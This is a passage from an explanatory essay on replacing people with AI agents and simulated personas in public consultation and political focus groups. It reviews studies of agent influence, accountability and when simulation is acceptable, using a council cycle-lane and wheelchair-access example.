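| Fairness | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The comparison also favors the agents because "direct discussion" involved no other people. When the researchers asked participants to compare pluralistic agents with a discussion among humans, which the study hadn't included, opinion split evenly. A council therefore can't use the results to judge how such agents would compare with a public meeting.

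Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented their opinions accurately. Differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction between sending an agent and taking part directly, so a more accurate agent probably wouldn't have closed that gap. Some participants complained that they had no control after the interview, and one felt that the agent had been "steamrolled". People who took part directly also revised their own budgets slightly more, by an average of 15.4 percentage points compared with 13.9 for those who sent an agent.

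The interview gives an agent a mandate from one person, only on the subjects it covered. Suppose a member of the access panel can't attend the meeting and briefs an agent about her ramp and the pharmacy. If the transport officer then offers bays 80 metres away, which she never discussed, the agent has no instructions. Political theorists distinguish delegates, who follow their constituents' wishes, from trustees, who use their own judgement. Her agent would have to switch from delegate to trustee just when the decision affects her most. She also couldn't authorise it to speak for other wheelchair users, because she has no right to speak for them herself.

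### Wordy, stubborn and last to speak

Before involving people, Anthis and colleagues ran agents that represented simulated personas. In 1,000 open-ended discussions, the agents agreed on a policy statement in the earliest possible round, and the personas were easily satisfied. The researchers switched the task to dividing a budget to force a conflict, since more money for one priority means less for another.

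They then analysed 5,947 budget discussions in which they randomly varied each agent's instructions, its place in the speaking order and the model behind it. They measured influence by how close the group's final budget came to the one the persona had wanted:

$$\text{similarity} = 100 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{4}|p_i - g_i|$$

*p* is the percentage the persona wanted for each priority, and *g* is the percentage it got in the group's budget. If a persona wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settled on 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, half of which is 20, so the similarity is 80.

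Agents had more influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages or to be less cooperative, and when they spoke later. Stating the persona's preferred figures also helped, and stating them honestly helped more than exaggerating them. Instructions to argue logically instead of emotionally made no significant difference. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those on Mistral Large had the least.

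Long-winded and stubborn people also get their way in real meetings, but a chair can see this and cut them off. With agents, the advantage may come from a line in a private prompt or from a more expensive model. If the panel member tells her agent to be brief and polite while the shop owner tells his to concede nothing, the final plan may shift towards his position for reasons unrelated to parking. In the human study, 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent can speak, though they haven't tested this, and recommend using agents to amplify people's input without replacing it.

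### Parties and governments that consult simulated publics

Political parties already have reasons to simulate voters instead of interviewing them. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who has studied campaign technology since 1996, said she expected simulated focus groups to be the next cutting-edge tool in the 2028 presidential race. She worries that politicians will repeat an artificial picture of public opinion until it shapes what people believe about one another.

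Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Plastic Voters*, set conditions for when a political party can use a simulated focus group. The party must first decide what the group is for. If it wants to learn how voters form and defend their views together, it needs real people, whatever the stakes. If it wants to compare messages or test a plan against different scenarios, it can use simulation, but the requirements are stricter when a mistake would do more harm.

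| Purpose and stakes | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Comparing messages for internal brainstorming | Prompted personas, or personas based on voter data |
| Comparing messages to guide reversible decisions | Personas based on voter data, with real people correcting them as needed |
| Comparing messages before paid advertising or targeting | Personas that real people have helped to correct, then a live test before use |
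| Learning how voters form views together | A human focus group, with AI only assisting |

In an example from Novelli and colleagues, a party uses personas to narrow three messages down, then finds that real swing voters prefer the one that the simulation ranked second. The party can use simulation to decide what to test, but only people can authorise what it does. Novelli and colleagues also want one team to commission a simulation and another to interpret it, because a faction could otherwise rerun the simulation until it gets the answer it wants. They would ban three uses: designing attacks by simulating another party's voters, discouraging targeted groups from voting, and refining disinformation. They concede that someone would have to enforce these bans.

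Their rule about focus groups rests partly on faults in current models, such as excessive agreement and fading personas. Better models could weaken that part of the argument. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that simulated deliberation differs from real deliberation "not in fidelity but in kind", because agents start without the variety of perspectives that makes deliberation valuable. This is also partly a claim about current models, since agents built from long interviews might start with more variety. The rule that only people can authorise a decision is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how well the agents perform.

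Governments often have a legal duty to consult the public, and eWeek's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* argues that synthetic publics must not replace input that the law requires. Luo and colleagues add that a simulation can make a political choice look technical. For example, whether a street should serve cyclists or drivers is a question of competing values, but residents who don't understand the model can't easily dispute its results. Luo and colleagues want the official record to name who commissioned the simulation, who chose its scenarios and who validated it, and they want residents to have a formal way to challenge it. Otherwise the developer, the council and the officer can each blame another for the decision.

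### Slow, costly or harmful consultation

Agnew and colleagues reviewed 16 papers and products that propose replacing human participants with models. Fourteen cited speed as a reason, eight cited lower cost, eight cited the chance to include more kinds of people, and six cited protecting participants from harm. Protection from harm is the hardest reason to dismiss. One proposal gives the example of testing what to say to a suicidal person, where a mistake with a real participant could be fatal. Agnew and colleagues accept that the practical faults of current models don't defeat this argument. Wang and colleagues also allow simulation for pilot studies, for studies that would otherwise be too expensive, and for material that would distress participants.

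Anthis and colleagues add cases in which the public can't take part directly, because the subject requires long training or the discussion relies on confidential information. If a few officials would otherwise decide alone, an agent that has at least interviewed some of the people affected may be an improvement.

The usual reply is that a quick substitute won't stay confined to such cases. Novelli and colleagues expect campaign staff under pressure to choose a simulation that takes hours over focus groups that take weeks. After several elections, the party may have lost the skills it needs to listen to voters, such as telling polite agreement from real enthusiasm, and it can't rebuild them in the middle of a crisis. They acknowledge that people have made similar predictions about calculators and satellite navigation, and that a party that never ran focus groups has less to lose.

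This is a forecast, and none of these papers measures whether simulation has reduced real consultation. But there are signs that the pressure exists. *It's kind of like magic*, a *New Statesman* article (Key, 2026), describes pollsters replacing people with synthetic voters. Ye and colleagues, whose software makes simulated populations very cheap, warn users not to substitute it for engagement with affected communities on consequential decisions. Users face no penalty for ignoring this warning, and following it may take them weeks.

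AI can also make real consultation cheaper by automating the questions while people still give the answers. Key joins a call on which Jon Nash, co-founder of the research company Prime Radiant, demonstrates a virtual interviewer that asks questions by phone in a synthetic voice.

### The wheelchair user's seat

The council can consult its existing disability access panel about the cycle lane, and a question about 80 metres of pavement takes minutes to ask. Cost might justify simulating a thousand residents, but it can't justify simulating one wheelchair user when the council can easily phone real ones.

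The argument from harm is stronger for some tasks than others. Asking panel members whether the bays would work is unlikely to distress them, but asking them to act out an angry confrontation ten times so that the transport officer can practise might. An agent could reasonably take that part. Panel members may also be tired of unpaid requests to comment on street designs. Agnew and colleagues suggest asking people whether they want to give up their role before replacing them.

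If the panel agrees to a simulation, its members should be involved from the start. Luo and colleagues distinguish between giving a community real influence over a simulation's design and showing it the results afterwards. Panel members could decide whether the persona uses a powered or manual wheelchair, add questions that officers wouldn't think of, and strike out lines that sound like an outsider's idea of disability. They might also reject the single seat, since someone who drives an adapted van and someone who comes by bus need different things from the same street.

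The staff could then take the agent's objections to the panel as questions, noting that software produced them. If the agent accepts the bays, the minutes should record only that the officer tested the offer in a simulation. The panel's own answer should appear under the names of the members who gave it, so that other wheelchair users know whom to challenge.
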